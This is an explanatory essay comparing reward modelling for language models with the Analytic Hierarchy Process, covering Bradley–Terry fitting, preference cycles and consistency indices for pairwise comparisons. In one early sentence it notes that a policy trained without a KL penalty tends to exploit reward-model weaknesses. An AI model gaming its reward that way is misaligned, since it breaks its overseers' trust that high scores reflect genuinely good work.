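# Learning from sparse and inconsistent human comparisons: what group decision analysis offers reward modelling

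## How reward models and decision analysts turn comparisons into scores

Reward modelling is the stage of training a large language model that turns people's choices between answers into a numerical score, which further training then tries to raise. It relies on comparisons, each a judgment of which of two items is better. Comparisons are easy to make but hard to combine, because nobody can judge every pair, different people disagree, and the same person may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

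Operations researchers faced the problem of sparse and inconsistent comparisons long before language models existed. Group decision analysis is the study of how to combine several experts' judgments into scores when they assess alternatives on several attributes. It developed around choices such as which house to buy or which employee to promote, and its practitioners have ways to measure contradictions and fill gaps in the judgments. These methods carry over to reward modelling to the extent that the two fields compute the same thing from the same kind of data. Their mathematics is almost the same, but they apply it to different kinds of judgments.

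### How training on preferences works

A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of documents. Developers then usually fine-tune it on model answers that people wrote. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers go further because good written answers are expensive and because, for qualities such as tone or harmlessness, people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one. So the developers sample two or more responses to the same prompt, and an annotator, a person who makes comparisons for training, picks the best. In one record from PRISM, a public dataset, the prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that political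 positions can change.

From many such records developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each response to a prompt a single score. They often take a pretrained language model, remove its last layer and attach a small one that outputs one number. In the final stage the policy, which is the language model under training, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm maximises

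E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, π is the policy, and π_ref is the fine-tuned model that training started from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the output probabilities of π differ from those of π_ref, and τ sets how strongly that difference is penalised. Developers include the penalty because reward models are imperfect, and an unconstrained policy tends to exploit their weaknesses.

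Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one item to another equal the difference of their scores. If p is the probability that an annotator prefers i to j, the log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)), and the model is

ln(p/(1−p)) = r(i) − r(j), or equivalently p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(i) − r(j)))

In the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Bradley and Terry published the model in 1952, but Zermelo had already used it for chess in 1928 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it by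 assuming that the annotator perceives each response's true score plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, this assumption gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula.

Training then looks for the scores under which the recorded choices were most probable. Write y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser of a comparison. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is the average over all comparisons of

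−ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the winner's score already leads by one point, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the winner trails by one point. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability the model had given to the opposite outcome, so surprising choices move the scores most. The formula uses only score differences, so adding five points to every response to a prompt changes nothing, and a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, adjust the policy without a separate reward model but keep the same link between choices and score differences.

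As of 2026, preferences are one of several training signals. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward correctness directly. They use comparisons for other judgements, such as which of two poems is better or which explanation is clearer. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course on post-training, Lambert describes laboratories buying human comparisons from vendors, typically in contracts of about $500,000, and throwing away much of the first batches. Other comparisons come from users, as when ChatGPT shows two completions side by side. Annotators often mark how much better the winner is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one. Almost every pipeline then reduces the mark to "chosen" and "rejected" before computing the loss.

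Some comparisons involve no human annotator. A developer can prompt a model once with an instruction to write in lowercase and once without it, and record the lowercase response as the winner. An LLM judge, a language model used in place of the annotator, can compare any two responses. Liu and colleagues list reinforcement learning from such AI feedback among the method's recent extensions. Judge models also help to evaluate the finished policy by comparing its responses with those of other models. Lambert considers the right balance of human and machine feedback an open question.

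### The decision analyst's matrix

The best-known method for scoring alternatives from paired judgments is the Analytic Hierarchy Process. Its inventor, Saaty, illustrates it in *How to make a decision* (1990) with a family choosing among three houses, which are the alternatives. The family judges them on eight attributes, which Saaty calls criteria, including size, neighbourhood and financing. For each criterion, the family compares the houses in pairs and states how many times better one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. A score of 1 means equal, 3 moderately better, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely, with the even numbers for compromises.

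The answers fill a pairwise comparison matrix, a table whose entry a(i,j) gives how many times better item i is than item j. The reverse entry a(j,i) is 1/a(i,j), so three houses need only three judgments. The family gave these answers on size.

| Size | House A | House B | House C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House A | 1 | 6 | 8 | 0.754 |
| House B | 1/6 | 1 | 4 | 0.181 |
| House C | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.065 |

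One way to get the scores is to take the geometric mean of each row (3.63, 0.87 and 0.31) and divide each by their total. These scores w minimise the sum of the squared differences between ln a(i,j) and ln(w(i)/w(j)), so they are a least-squares fit on the logarithmic scale. Saaty prefers the matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives the same scores for three items. The family also compared the criteria to obtain weights, and the weighted totals were 0.396 for house A, 0.341 for B and 0.263 for C. The family bought A, even though it did worst on financing, which carried a third of the weight.

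When several experts each supply a matrix, *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, 1999) calls for merging the matrices arithmetically, without majority votes or forced consensus. A common rule is to take the geometric mean of the experts' entries for each pair, which preserves the reciprocal pattern.

Analysts call a matrix consistent when

a(i,k) = a(i,j) · a(j,k) for every i, j and k

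Brunelli (2016), in *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, illustrates consistency with a simple example: if one item is twice as good as a second, and the second twice as good as a third, the first should be four times as good as the third. This condition is stronger than transitivity, which requires only that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The family's comparisons on size were transitive but not consistent. A consistent answer for A against C would have been 6 × 4 = 24, but the family answered 8 and could not have answered 24 because the scale stops at 9. Some of the inconsistency that analysts find therefore comes from the scale's limit, and Brunelli mentions methods for reducing it. A consistency index measures, in a single number, how far a set of comparisons is from meeting the condition.

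Consistency matters because scores can reproduce a table of comparisons exactly only if the table is consistent. In Saaty's example, the table of weight ratios for a set of stones is automatically consistent, and any column gives the stones' relative weights. Conversely, every consistent matrix has entries w(i)/w(j) for some positive scores w, which are unique except for the choice of unit.

### The same condition on both sides

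Suppose now that the entry a(i,j) is the odds that an annotator prefers i to j, so that a(i,j) = p/(1−p). Its logarithm is then the log-odds of the Bradley–Terry model. Call it ℓ(i,j). Multiplication becomes addition, and since ℓ(k,i) = −ℓ(i,k), the consistency condition turns into

ℓ(i,j) + ℓ(j,k) + ℓ(k,i) = 0

Consistent log-odds sum to zero around the triangle. If we read the family's size judgments as odds, the sum is ln 6 + ln 4 − ln 8, or about 1.10.

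Real data rarely contain every triangle, so both fields use a comparison graph, in which items are points and a line joins each pair that somebody compared. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (Csató and Bozóki, 2026) gives an example with four alternatives and two missing comparisons, whose graph is a square. The square contains no triangles, but the four judgments around its edge can still contradict one another. Consistency therefore requires the log-odds to sum to zero around every loop in the graph, whatever its length.

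Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that on a connected graph, with no probability equal to 0 or 1, a scalar reward can reproduce the log-odds if and only if they sum to zero around every loop. If scores exist, the log-odds around a loop are differences such as (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)), which cancel. For the converse, one item gets the score zero, and every other item's score is found by adding up log-odds along a path to it. Two paths to the same item form a loop, so if all loops sum to zero, both paths give the same score, and the resulting scores fit every comparison.

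Gyarmati, Orbán-Mihálykó and colleagues (2022), in *The incomplete Analytic Hierarchy Process and Bradley-Terry model*, reached the same result from the decision-analysis side. They build a matrix from ratios of wins to losses and show that it is consistent exactly when some set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces the ratios. In that case the Bradley–Terry fit, the logarithmic least-squares fit and Saaty's eigenvector all give the same scores, even with comparisons missing, provided the graph of comparisons is connected. When the data are inconsistent, the methods give different scores, though the differences can be small. In an example with four items, they lowered the favourite's chance of beating the runner-up from 73% to 53% and left the other five pairs unchanged. The favourite's share of the total score was then 0.466 under Bradley–Terry, 0.484 under least squares and 0.485 under the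 eigenvector method. All three methods kept the same order.

The condition is demanding because n items have n(n−1)/2 pair probabilities, while the model has only n−1 free scores to fit them with (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). With four responses, three scores have to fit six probabilities, and with a hundred, 99 scores have to fit 4,950. A reward model drops the cyclic part of the comparisons, which no assignment of scores can reproduce, without any warning in its output.

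The match also depends on using log-odds. The older Thurstone–Mosteller model assumes normally distributed errors, so a different transformation of the probabilities has to sum to zero. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits, so the choice matters more for the theory than for the scores.

### Stated intensity and frequency of choice

The algebra works for any positive numbers, but Saaty's method and Bradley–Terry obtain them differently. In Saaty's method, a(i,j) is an intensity that one person states once, taking the lesser item as the unit and judging how many times better the other is. Bradley–Terry odds express how often one item is chosen over the other. Odds of 3 mean that i wins 75% of the time, over repeated judgments by one person or pooled judgments from many. Gyarmati and colleagues themselves describe the two families of models as significantly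 different in their fundamental concepts.

How consistently annotators prefer one answer can differ greatly from how strongly they prefer it. If two answers are identical except for one spelling mistake, a careful annotator asked a hundred times picks the clean one every time, so the odds have no upper limit. Yet the same annotator would call it "barely" better, which is at most a 2 on Saaty's scale. If half the annotators love one poem and the other half love another in the opposite style, the pooled odds are even. A reward model that fits those odds gives the poems equal scores, although every annotator would have stated a 7 for their favourite over the other.

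Inconsistency means something different in each case too. Saaty treats it as small errors in an expert's estimates of ratios, and the expert can be asked again. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that individual choices are random, so a single contradictory choice does not violate it. Hamilton and colleagues state the loop condition as a requirement that the chance that i beats j, j beats k and k beats i equals the chance of the same loop in reverse. This allows cycles, as long as they are equally likely in both directions. If three responses are equally good and each comparison is a coin toss, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

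Pairs judged only once also pose a practical problem. Their record is one win to zero, so the ratio of wins to losses is undefined and can't be entered in the matrix. Gyarmati and colleagues leave such pairs out. A rating of how strongly the annotator prefers one option could fill the entry from a single judgment, but most pipelines discard these ratings.

### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose a model has written four responses, A, B, C and D, to one prompt. Annotators have compared four of the six possible pairs once each, and preferred A to B, B to C, C to A and C to D.

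The data are incomplete because nobody compared A with D or B with D. They are also sparse, since each compared pair has only one judgment, far too few to estimate how often one option is preferred to the other. Finally, they are intransitive because the preferences among A, B and C form a cycle. These faults are independent. With a thousand votes on each of the same four pairs, the data would no longer be sparse but would still be incomplete, and the cycle might or might not remain.

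Comparisons can be inconsistent even when the majority preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose annotators prefer A to B two times in three, B to C two times in three, and A to C three times in four. Every majority matches the order A, B, C. But odds of 2 for A over B and 2 for B over C require odds of 4 for A over C, which is 80%, and annotators chose A only 75% of the time. The log-odds around the triangle sum to 0.29 rather than zero, so no scores fit all three frequencies exactly.

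Fitting the four single judgments gives A, B and C equal scores, because each wins once and loses once in the cycle. D lost its only comparison, so the loss keeps shrinking as D's score falls, and no finite score is best. The only evidence comparing A with D is indirect, through C. If the annotators had compared only A with B and C with D, the comparison graph would have two disconnected parts, and neither field could put all four responses on a common scale from the comparisons alone.

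In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) say that incomplete and unbalanced data are almost universal in internet applications, where a typical film viewer has rated a tiny fraction of the catalogue and a few blockbusters get most of the ratings. They also warn against assuming that every cycle is a mistake.

### Cycles in one person and cycles in a crowd

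Suppose three annotators rank three responses, the first as A over B over C, the second as B over C over A, and the third as C over A over B. Each ranking is transitive, but in the pooled votes A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. This is the Condorcet paradox of voting theory. No scalar reward can reproduce these results, because differences in reward must sum to zero around the cycle, while the observed log-odds are ln 2 for each pair and sum to 2.08. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts 50% for each pair even though the observed split is two thirds to one third.

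Suppose a decision analyst had asked the same people how strongly they preferred each response, and every annotator had called each response twice as good as the next one down, and therefore the top four times as good as the bottom. Each annotator's matrix would be consistent. For A against B, the three entries would be 2, 1/4 and 2, whose geometric mean is 1, and the other two pairs would also have a geometric mean of 1. The merged matrix would therefore show a three-way tie and no inconsistency.

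Saaty argues that ratio judgments of this kind are not subject to the impossibility theorem on combining individual preferences, which concerns rankings. But combining ratio judgments this way treats one person's "twice" as equal to another's. If the first annotator says "three times" where the others say "twice", A comes out ahead, even though only that annotator's way of talking has changed.

A single annotator can produce the same cycle. Jiang and colleagues note that this may happen to anyone who judges by several criteria. Suppose an annotator ranks three responses A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on brevity; and C, A, B on tone, and always picks the response that is better on two of the three criteria. The annotator will choose A over B, B over C and C over A every time. Fatigue or a slip can also cause a cycle, but that kind should disappear when the annotator looks again.

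Decision analysts routinely ask experts who have contradicted themselves to reconsider. In the majority cycle, each of the three annotators is consistent, so pressing any of them to change an answer would replace a sincere judgment with a convenient one. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs to know who made each comparison and to have several comparisons from the same person on the same prompt.

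## Inconsistency as error: the indices that measure it

Decision analysts have usually treated contradictory comparisons as mistakes. A suitable set of n − 1 comparisons is enough to score n items, as Csató (2018) notes in *Axiomatizations of inconsistency indices for triads*, and analysts can use each further comparison to check the others. Suppose an expert says that A is three times as good as B, that B is twice as good as C, and that A and C are equally good. The first two answers imply that A is six times as good as C, so if the items have fixed values, at least one of the three answers is wrong. The analyst can tell this without knowing the values.

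This is valuable because the right answers are usually unknown. An analyst who knew the right scores would not need the expert, and a developer who buys comparisons of poems cannot look up which poem is better. Contradictions also seem to reveal something about the person. Brunelli and Fedrizzi (2013), in *Axiomatic properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, argue that very intransitive judgments probably come from someone who cannot tell the alternatives apart. Beyond some tolerable level of inconsistency, judgments look "uninformed, random, or arbitrary", in the words of *On the Properties of the Priority Deriving Procedure* (2014). Csató argues more cautiously that strong inconsistency suggests a problem, perhaps that the person misunderstood the questions, but that consistency does not prove a person rational. Rutka and Smarzewski (2026), in *Inconsistency in the analytic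 hierarchy process under data uncertainties*, still hold the classical view. They call insufficiently consistent matrices meaningless and unreliable, and want the expert to repair them or the analyst to exclude them.

### Saaty's index and the random benchmark

To act on this view, an analyst needs to know how much inconsistency is too much. Saaty's answer came with his eigenvector method, which *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (2026) describes as still the most popular way to get scores from a matrix. The scores w and the matrix's largest eigenvalue λmax satisfy, for every item i,

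a(i,1)·w(1)/w(i) + a(i,2)·w(2)/w(i) + … + a(i,n)·w(n)/w(i) = λmax

In a consistent matrix every a(i,j) equals w(i)/w(j), so each of the n terms is 1 and λmax is n. In any other matrix λmax is larger. Saaty's consistency index is

CI = (λmax − n) / (n − 1)

CI is the average of (e + 1/e − 2)/2 over all pairs, where e is the factor by which an answer overstates the ratio of the two fitted scores. The 1/e appears because the reverse entry understates its ratio by the same factor. Each pair's term is zero if e is exactly 1 and positive otherwise. The term is 0.017 for an answer that is off by a factor of 1.2, and 0.25 for one that is off by a factor of 2.

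The expert above gave a(1,2) = 3, a(2,3) = 2 and a(1,3) = 1, but consistency would require a(1,3) = 6. The scores are 0.464, 0.281 and 0.255. Each answer differs from its fitted ratio by the same factor, 1.82, which is the cube root of 6. This gives λmax ≈ 3.37 and CI ≈ 0.18.

Whether 0.18 is a lot depends on the number of items. Saaty therefore filled many matrices with random values from his scale and averaged their CI. This average is the random index RI. Obata and Shiraishi (2026), in *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices*, list it as 0.58 for three items, 0.90 for four, 1.12 for five and 1.49 for ten. (When comparisons are missing, the appropriate benchmark also depends on the comparison graph, the subject of *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (2025).) The consistency ratio is

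CR = CI / RI

and Saaty recommended accepting a matrix if CR is at most 0.1, that is, if it is at most a tenth as inconsistent as random answers. The expert's ratio is 0.32, so Saaty would ask for the comparisons again.

In Saaty's own house-buying example, the family's judgments on size (6, 4 and 8) are more consistent but still fail, with a CR of 0.117. Had the family answered 9 instead of 8, the CR would have been 0.093 and the matrix would have passed.

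### Other ways to measure the same misfit

The geometric consistency index belongs to the least-squares method and uses its scores w:

GCI = 2/((n − 1)(n − 2)) · Σ ln²(a(i,j)·w(j)/w(i)), summed over all pairs i < j

The sum is the squared error that remains after fitting the scores on the logarithmic scale. Its divisor, (n − 1)(n − 2)/2, is the number of comparisons beyond the n − 1 needed to determine the scores. The GCI is therefore the residual variance of the fit. For the expert's triad (three items and the comparisons among them), it is 3 × (ln 1.82)², or about 1.07.

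Koczkodaj's index needs no scores. It compares each direct judgment with the indirect one through a third item and keeps only the worst case:

K = the largest value, over all triads, of 1 − min(q, 1/q), where q = a(i,j)·a(j,k)/a(i,k)

K runs from 0 to 1. The expert's triad has q = 6, so K = 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. Koczkodaj's threshold is 1/3, which allows a direct judgment to differ from the indirect one by a factor of at most 1.5. Peláez and Lamata's index, CI*, uses the same q but averages q + 1/q − 2 over all triads, which gives 4.17 here.

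Many group decision methods work instead with fuzzy preference relations, in which the expert gives a degree of preference p(i,j) between 0 and 1. A degree of 0.5 means indifference, 1 means absolute preference, and p(i,j) + p(j,i) = 1. Consistency here means additive transitivity:

p(i,k) = p(i,j) + p(j,k) − 0.5

*Consensus and Consistency Level Optimization of Fuzzy Preference Relation* (Das and Kar, 2014) sets out the usual measure of consistency. The analyst estimates each preference degree through each possible third item, in three algebraically different ways, and averages the absolute gaps between these estimates and the stated degree. The largest possible gap is 1.5, so multiplying by 2/3 puts the error between 0 and 1. The consistency level is 1 minus the average error over all pairs, so a higher number means greater consistency.

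The formula p = ½(1 + log₉ a) converts Saaty's ratios into such degrees. The expert's ratios of 3, 2 and 1 become 0.75, 0.66 and 0.5. Under additive transitivity, the third degree would be 0.91 instead of 0.5. The gap is 0.41, and the consistency level is 0.73.

The measure gives misleading results if a developer treats these degrees as choice probabilities, which they resemble. If annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they will prefer A to C 98.8% of the time. Additive transitivity would require 130%, which is impossible, so data that fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly get a consistency level of only 0.79. A developer would have to convert the probabilities to log-odds before applying the measure.

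For a single triad, all these indices depend only on L, the sum of the log-judgments around the loop, which must be zero for scores to fit. For the expert's triad, L is ln 6, or 1.79. K equals 1 − e^−|L|, the geometric index is L²/3, and the others are similar functions of L. The table also includes the family's size judgments and a mild preference cycle in which A is 1.1 times as good as B, B is 1.1 times as good as C, and C is 1.1 times as good as A.

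| Triad | Loop sum | CR | Geometric index | Koczkodaj's K | Fuzzy level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: 3, 2, 1 | 1.79 | 0.32 | 1.07 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Family: 6, 4, 8 | 1.10 | 0.117 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Mild cycle | 0.29 | 0.008 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.96 |

The expert's triad is the worst in every column, yet it contains no preference cycle, because A and C tie, though the tie does break transitivity. The family's judgments are fully transitive and still fail both thresholds. The only cycle passes both easily. If the entries are odds, it corresponds to majorities of 52% in each pair, which a developer might reasonably ignore. But these indices will miss weak cycles, and they need a magnitude for every pair. Data that record only winners allow simpler counts, such as a cycle incidence rate.

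### What a good index should satisfy

Analysts proposed most of these indices separately and on intuition. Brunelli and Fedrizzi suggested five requirements for judging them. An index should give all consistent matrices the same value and give no inconsistent matrix that value. It should not change when the items are renamed, and it should change only slightly when a judgment does. It should never fall when one entry of a consistent matrix moves further from its proper value, or when every preference is intensified by raising all the entries to the same power.

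Saaty's index, the geometric index and CI* meet all five requirements. Four other published indices each fail at least one. The harmonic index, for example, can fall towards zero as contradictory preferences become more intense.

Barzilai's "relative error" is the share of the squared log-judgments that the best scores leave unexplained. It is 63% for the expert, 4% for the family and 100% for the mild cycle, and it would still be 100% if the cycle's strengths were 1.001 instead of 1.1. Brunelli and Fedrizzi count this jump near indifference as a defect, which it is if the analyst wants to know how large the contradictions are. But a developer may instead want to know how much of the annotators' expressed preference a reward model can reproduce, and for the mild cycle it can reproduce none.

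Csató found that requirements of this kind still allow strange indices. In his example, A and B are equally good, A is three times as good as C, and B is twice as good as C. Cutting C in half doubles the last two ratios but should not make the expert less consistent. An index that adds up the raw differences between stated and consistent values rises from 3.2 to 5, even though it meets the earlier requirements. Csató added two axioms to exclude such cases and showed that only one way of ranking triads by inconsistency then remains. Most known indices rank triads that way. For larger matrices, *Characterization of an inconsistency ranking for pairwise comparison matrices* (2016) gives axioms that only Koczkodaj's ranking satisfies, though it describes them as "rather theoretic".

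Some consistency indices that look different are proportional to each other, so reporting more than one of them adds no evidence. Brunelli, Critch and Fedrizzi (2010), in *A note on the proportionality between some consistency indices in the AHP*, proved that CI* is proportional to a coefficient of the matrix's characteristic polynomial, which Shiraishi and colleagues had proposed as a separate index. They also proved that the geometric index is proportional to an index for fuzzy relations that averages squared violations of additive transitivity. In log-odds, this second result means the geometric index is always one third of the average squared loop sum over all triads. At least when every pair has a judgment, measuring how far the best-fitting scores miss the judgments is therefore equivalent to measuring the contradictions within triads.

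With four or more items, other indices can disagree sharply. Koczkodaj and Szwarc considered a matrix in which every entry is 1 except for one pair. However extreme that one judgment is, Saaty's index tends to zero as the number of items grows. They thought this absurd and rejected the index. Brunelli replied that many schools would let a student's average recover from one dreadful grade if endless excellent ones followed. He then used the same example against K. If the odd entry is 2, K stays at 1/2 for any number of items, so the matrix always fails Koczkodaj's threshold, even though its CR with ten items is about 0.003. Brunelli also constructed two matrices of five items, one with contradictions in three of its ten triads and the other with contradictions in all ten. K is higher for the first because its worst triad is slightly worse.

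Brunelli compares the choice between an averaging index and K to the choice between an average and a maximum, both legitimate measures of size. In reward modelling, the choice should depend on the purpose. The training loss averages over all comparisons, so an averaging index is closer to how inconsistency will affect the model. K is more useful for finding a single bad label, because its value can be traced to the triad that produced it.

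### Where to draw the line

The thresholds have weaker foundations than the indices. Obata and Shiraishi write that Saaty's original guideline, CI ≤ 0.1, had no theoretical basis, and that even after he replaced CI with CR, it remained unclear whether 0.1 meant the same thing for matrices of different sizes. Brunelli notes that many indices have no threshold at all. Koczkodaj's threshold of 1/3 is hard to satisfy on Saaty's scale. The judgments 1, 1 and 2 fail it even though they contain the smallest possible departure from indifference. The house-buying family would have needed an answer of at least 16 for A against C to pass, but the scale ends at 9.

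Rutka and Smarzewski try to derive a threshold from the chance that someone who answers at random would pass. If the three entries of a triad are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probability that K is at most ε is

ε + ((1 − ε)/2) · ln(1 − ε)

At ε = 1/3 this probability is 20%, so about two of ten people answering at random would pass. Rutka and Smarzewski lower the threshold until the expected number of random respondents who pass is below one, which for ten experts and three items means about 0.18. For seven items, they replace Koczkodaj's full set of triads with seven that together contain each pair exactly once. Because these triads share no pairs, their probabilities of passing multiply, and a random matrix passes at 1/3 only about once in 83,000. The calculation still depends on what "random" means, and the 20% becomes 12% if entries range up to 9 instead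 of 1. But the threshold at least has a stated purpose, to catch people who click without reading, and a developer could use it for the same purpose.

CI* partly solves the size problem. Obata and Shiraishi propose that when each item is removed from a matrix in turn, the average index of the smaller matrices should equal the index of the full matrix. CI* meets this condition exactly, but Saaty's CI and CR do not. In experiments with 3,000 random matrices of each size from four to seven items, CI and CR departed most from this equality at four items, and CR came close to it from five items on. Four is a realistic number of responses to one prompt, so a developer who compares prompts with different numbers of responses has reason to prefer CI*.

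Bose (2025), in *Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning*, objects to using random matrices as a benchmark, because experts do not answer at random. He simulated 180,000 matrices of four to twelve items by starting from consistent scores and replacing each ratio with one of the five nearest values on Saaty's scale. He then counted preference reversals, in which the scores from a triad rank two items in the opposite order to the scores from the full matrix. A clustering algorithm split the matrices of each size into two groups according to the share of reversals and the largest reversal. Bose labelled the group with fewer reversals consistent and trained a logistic classifier to predict the labels. The classifier predicted 97% of the labels correctly, compared with 50% for the consistency ratio.

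The 97% result shows mainly that one algorithm can imitate another, because the labels came from the same two measures that the classifier received. The study used no human judgments, and it doesn't establish that the "inconsistent" group was careless. Its more useful finding is that the share of simulated experts who passed Saaty's threshold fell from 28% with four items to 0.3% with twelve, even though the rule for making errors was the same at every size.

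Bose also gives two six-item matrices on which the methods disagree. The first has a consistency ratio of 0.09 and 13 reversals out of a possible 60, and the second has a ratio of 0.10 and only 4 reversals. Saaty's rule accepts the first and narrowly rejects the second, while Bose's classifier does the opposite.

### Consistency is not accuracy

A more consistent matrix can give worse scores, although all of this assumes the opposite. Grzybowski (2015), in *New results on inconsistency indices*, found this by starting from known scores. In one example, the true scores of four items are 0.46, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.10. An expert using Saaty's scale makes two errors, and the eigenvector method puts the second and third items in the wrong order, with an average relative error of 19%. If the expert also calls the second item twice as good as the third, when the closest answer on the scale is 1, every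 index gets worse, and CI rises from 0.017 to 0.058. But the order is then correct and the average relative error falls to 10%, because the third error offsets the first two.

A perfectly consistent matrix can also give inaccurate scores. If the true scores are 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, an expert who rounds every ratio correctly to the nearest value on the scale produces a matrix for which all the indices are zero, but the resulting scores are off by 11% on average.

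Such examples might be rare, so Grzybowski simulated 240,000 matrices of four items. All had small random errors, and three quarters also had one large error. As CI rose from zero to about 0.06, the average error in a score rose from 0.018 to about 0.040. It hardly changed at higher CI, and was slightly lower, at 0.039, among the most inconsistent matrices. For four items, Saaty's threshold corresponds to a CI of 0.09, which is within the range where the error hardly changed. The average error was 0.0420 a little below the threshold and 0.0417 a little above it. In this simulation, rejecting the matrices just over the threshold would not have made the scores more accurate.

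The same numbers are evidence against the 0.1 threshold more than against measuring inconsistency. The most consistent matrices had less than half the average error of those near the threshold. When Grzybowski introduced a single error and gradually enlarged it, the indices and the errors in the scores rose together in every run. The link also grew stronger with more items, and an average of Koczkodaj's index over all triads followed the error much more steadily than CI did.

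A low index has another use, which does not require knowing the true scores. *On the similarity between ranking vectors in the pairwise comparison method* (Kułakowski, Mazurek and Strada, 2020) uses the inconsistency of a matrix to estimate how far the eigenvector and geometric-mean scores can differ. If the index is close to zero, the choice between the two methods matters little.

These replies work for errors that vary from one comparison to the next, as they did in Grzybowski's simulations. But an annotator who judges every answer by its length, and calls one twice as good as another when it is twice as long, gets a perfect result on every index.

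## Inconsistency as error: repairing comparisons before training

An analyst who sees contradictions as mistakes will want to remove them before computing scores. The analyst can ask the expert to reconsider some comparisons or use an algorithm to change them.

### Going back to the expert

Repeating every comparison is slow, so analysts look for the few that cause the inconsistency. Koczkodaj's index identifies the worst triad, but they can't tell from the triad alone which of its three judgments is wrong. One example is the expert who called A three times as good as B, B twice as good as C, and A and C equal. The judgments would become consistent if the first answer were changed to 1/2, the second to 1/3, or the third to 6.

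With more than three items, other triads provide evidence about which comparison to change. Brunelli points out that each comparison among n items belongs to n − 2 triads, so making one triad more consistent can make others less consistent. In his example with five items, raising one judgment from 7 to 7.5 makes one triad less consistent and two more consistent. The analyst therefore has to consider the whole matrix. In 1987, Harker proposed changing the entry whose adjustment lowers the matrix's largest eigenvalue fastest.

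Bozóki, Fülöp and Poesz (2013), in *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold*, look instead for the smallest number of entries that must change. They give each entry a switch, which is 0 if the entry must keep its value and 1 if it may change. A solver minimises the number of switches set to 1 while keeping the inconsistency index under its threshold. This is practical because the largest eigenvalue is a convex function of the logarithms of the entries. With Koczkodaj's index the constraints are simpler, since each only limits the sum of log-judgments around a triad.

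They tried the method on an example of Saaty's, in which someone compared six cities by their distance from Philadelphia. The 15 judgments have a consistency ratio (CR) of 0.073, which passes the usual threshold of 0.1. Bozóki and colleagues then planted three errors, one at a time:

- They changed Cairo against Chicago from 8 to 1/8. The ratio jumped to 0.58, and only one entry could bring it back under 0.1 by itself. It was the wrong one.
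- They changed the same entry from 8 to 2. The ratio rose to 0.108, and changing any one of six entries would have been enough. The expert might have to review all six, which is still fewer than 15.
- They reversed Cairo against Tokyo, from 1/3 to 3. The ratio rose only to 0.081, so the matrix still passed. Yet by the geometric-mean scores, this error makes Cairo the most distant city instead of Tokyo.

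Asking the expert again leaves the answers up to them and can reveal whether a contradiction was a slip. It works less well when the expert meant the original answers. If the expert insists on them, Bozóki and colleagues count the attempt as unsuccessful and want every comparison redone.

### Letting an algorithm make the change

Automatic repair needs no further answers. Some methods move every entry part of the way towards the ratio of the fitted scores, and others change as few entries as possible. The table shows the results of both approaches on the expert's triad, which starts with a CR of 0.32. The scores are geometric means, and each repair stops when the CR reaches 0.10.

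| Repair | A against B | B against C | A against C | Scores of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.464, 0.281, 0.255 |
| Adjust all three | 2.32 | 1.54 | 1.29 | 0.464, 0.281, 0.255 |
| Change A against B | 1.38 | 2 | 1 | 0.367, 0.372, 0.261 |
| Change B against C | 3 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.459, 0.215, 0.327 |
| Change A against C | 3 | 2 | 2.17 | 0.557, 0.260, 0.183 |

Adjusting all three entries improves the index but leaves the scores unchanged, because the geometric mean had already averaged out the contradiction. The other three repairs change the scores and produce three different rankings. Each multiplies or divides one entry by 2.17, so the size of the change gives no reason to prefer one of them, and only the expert could say which answer was the mistake.

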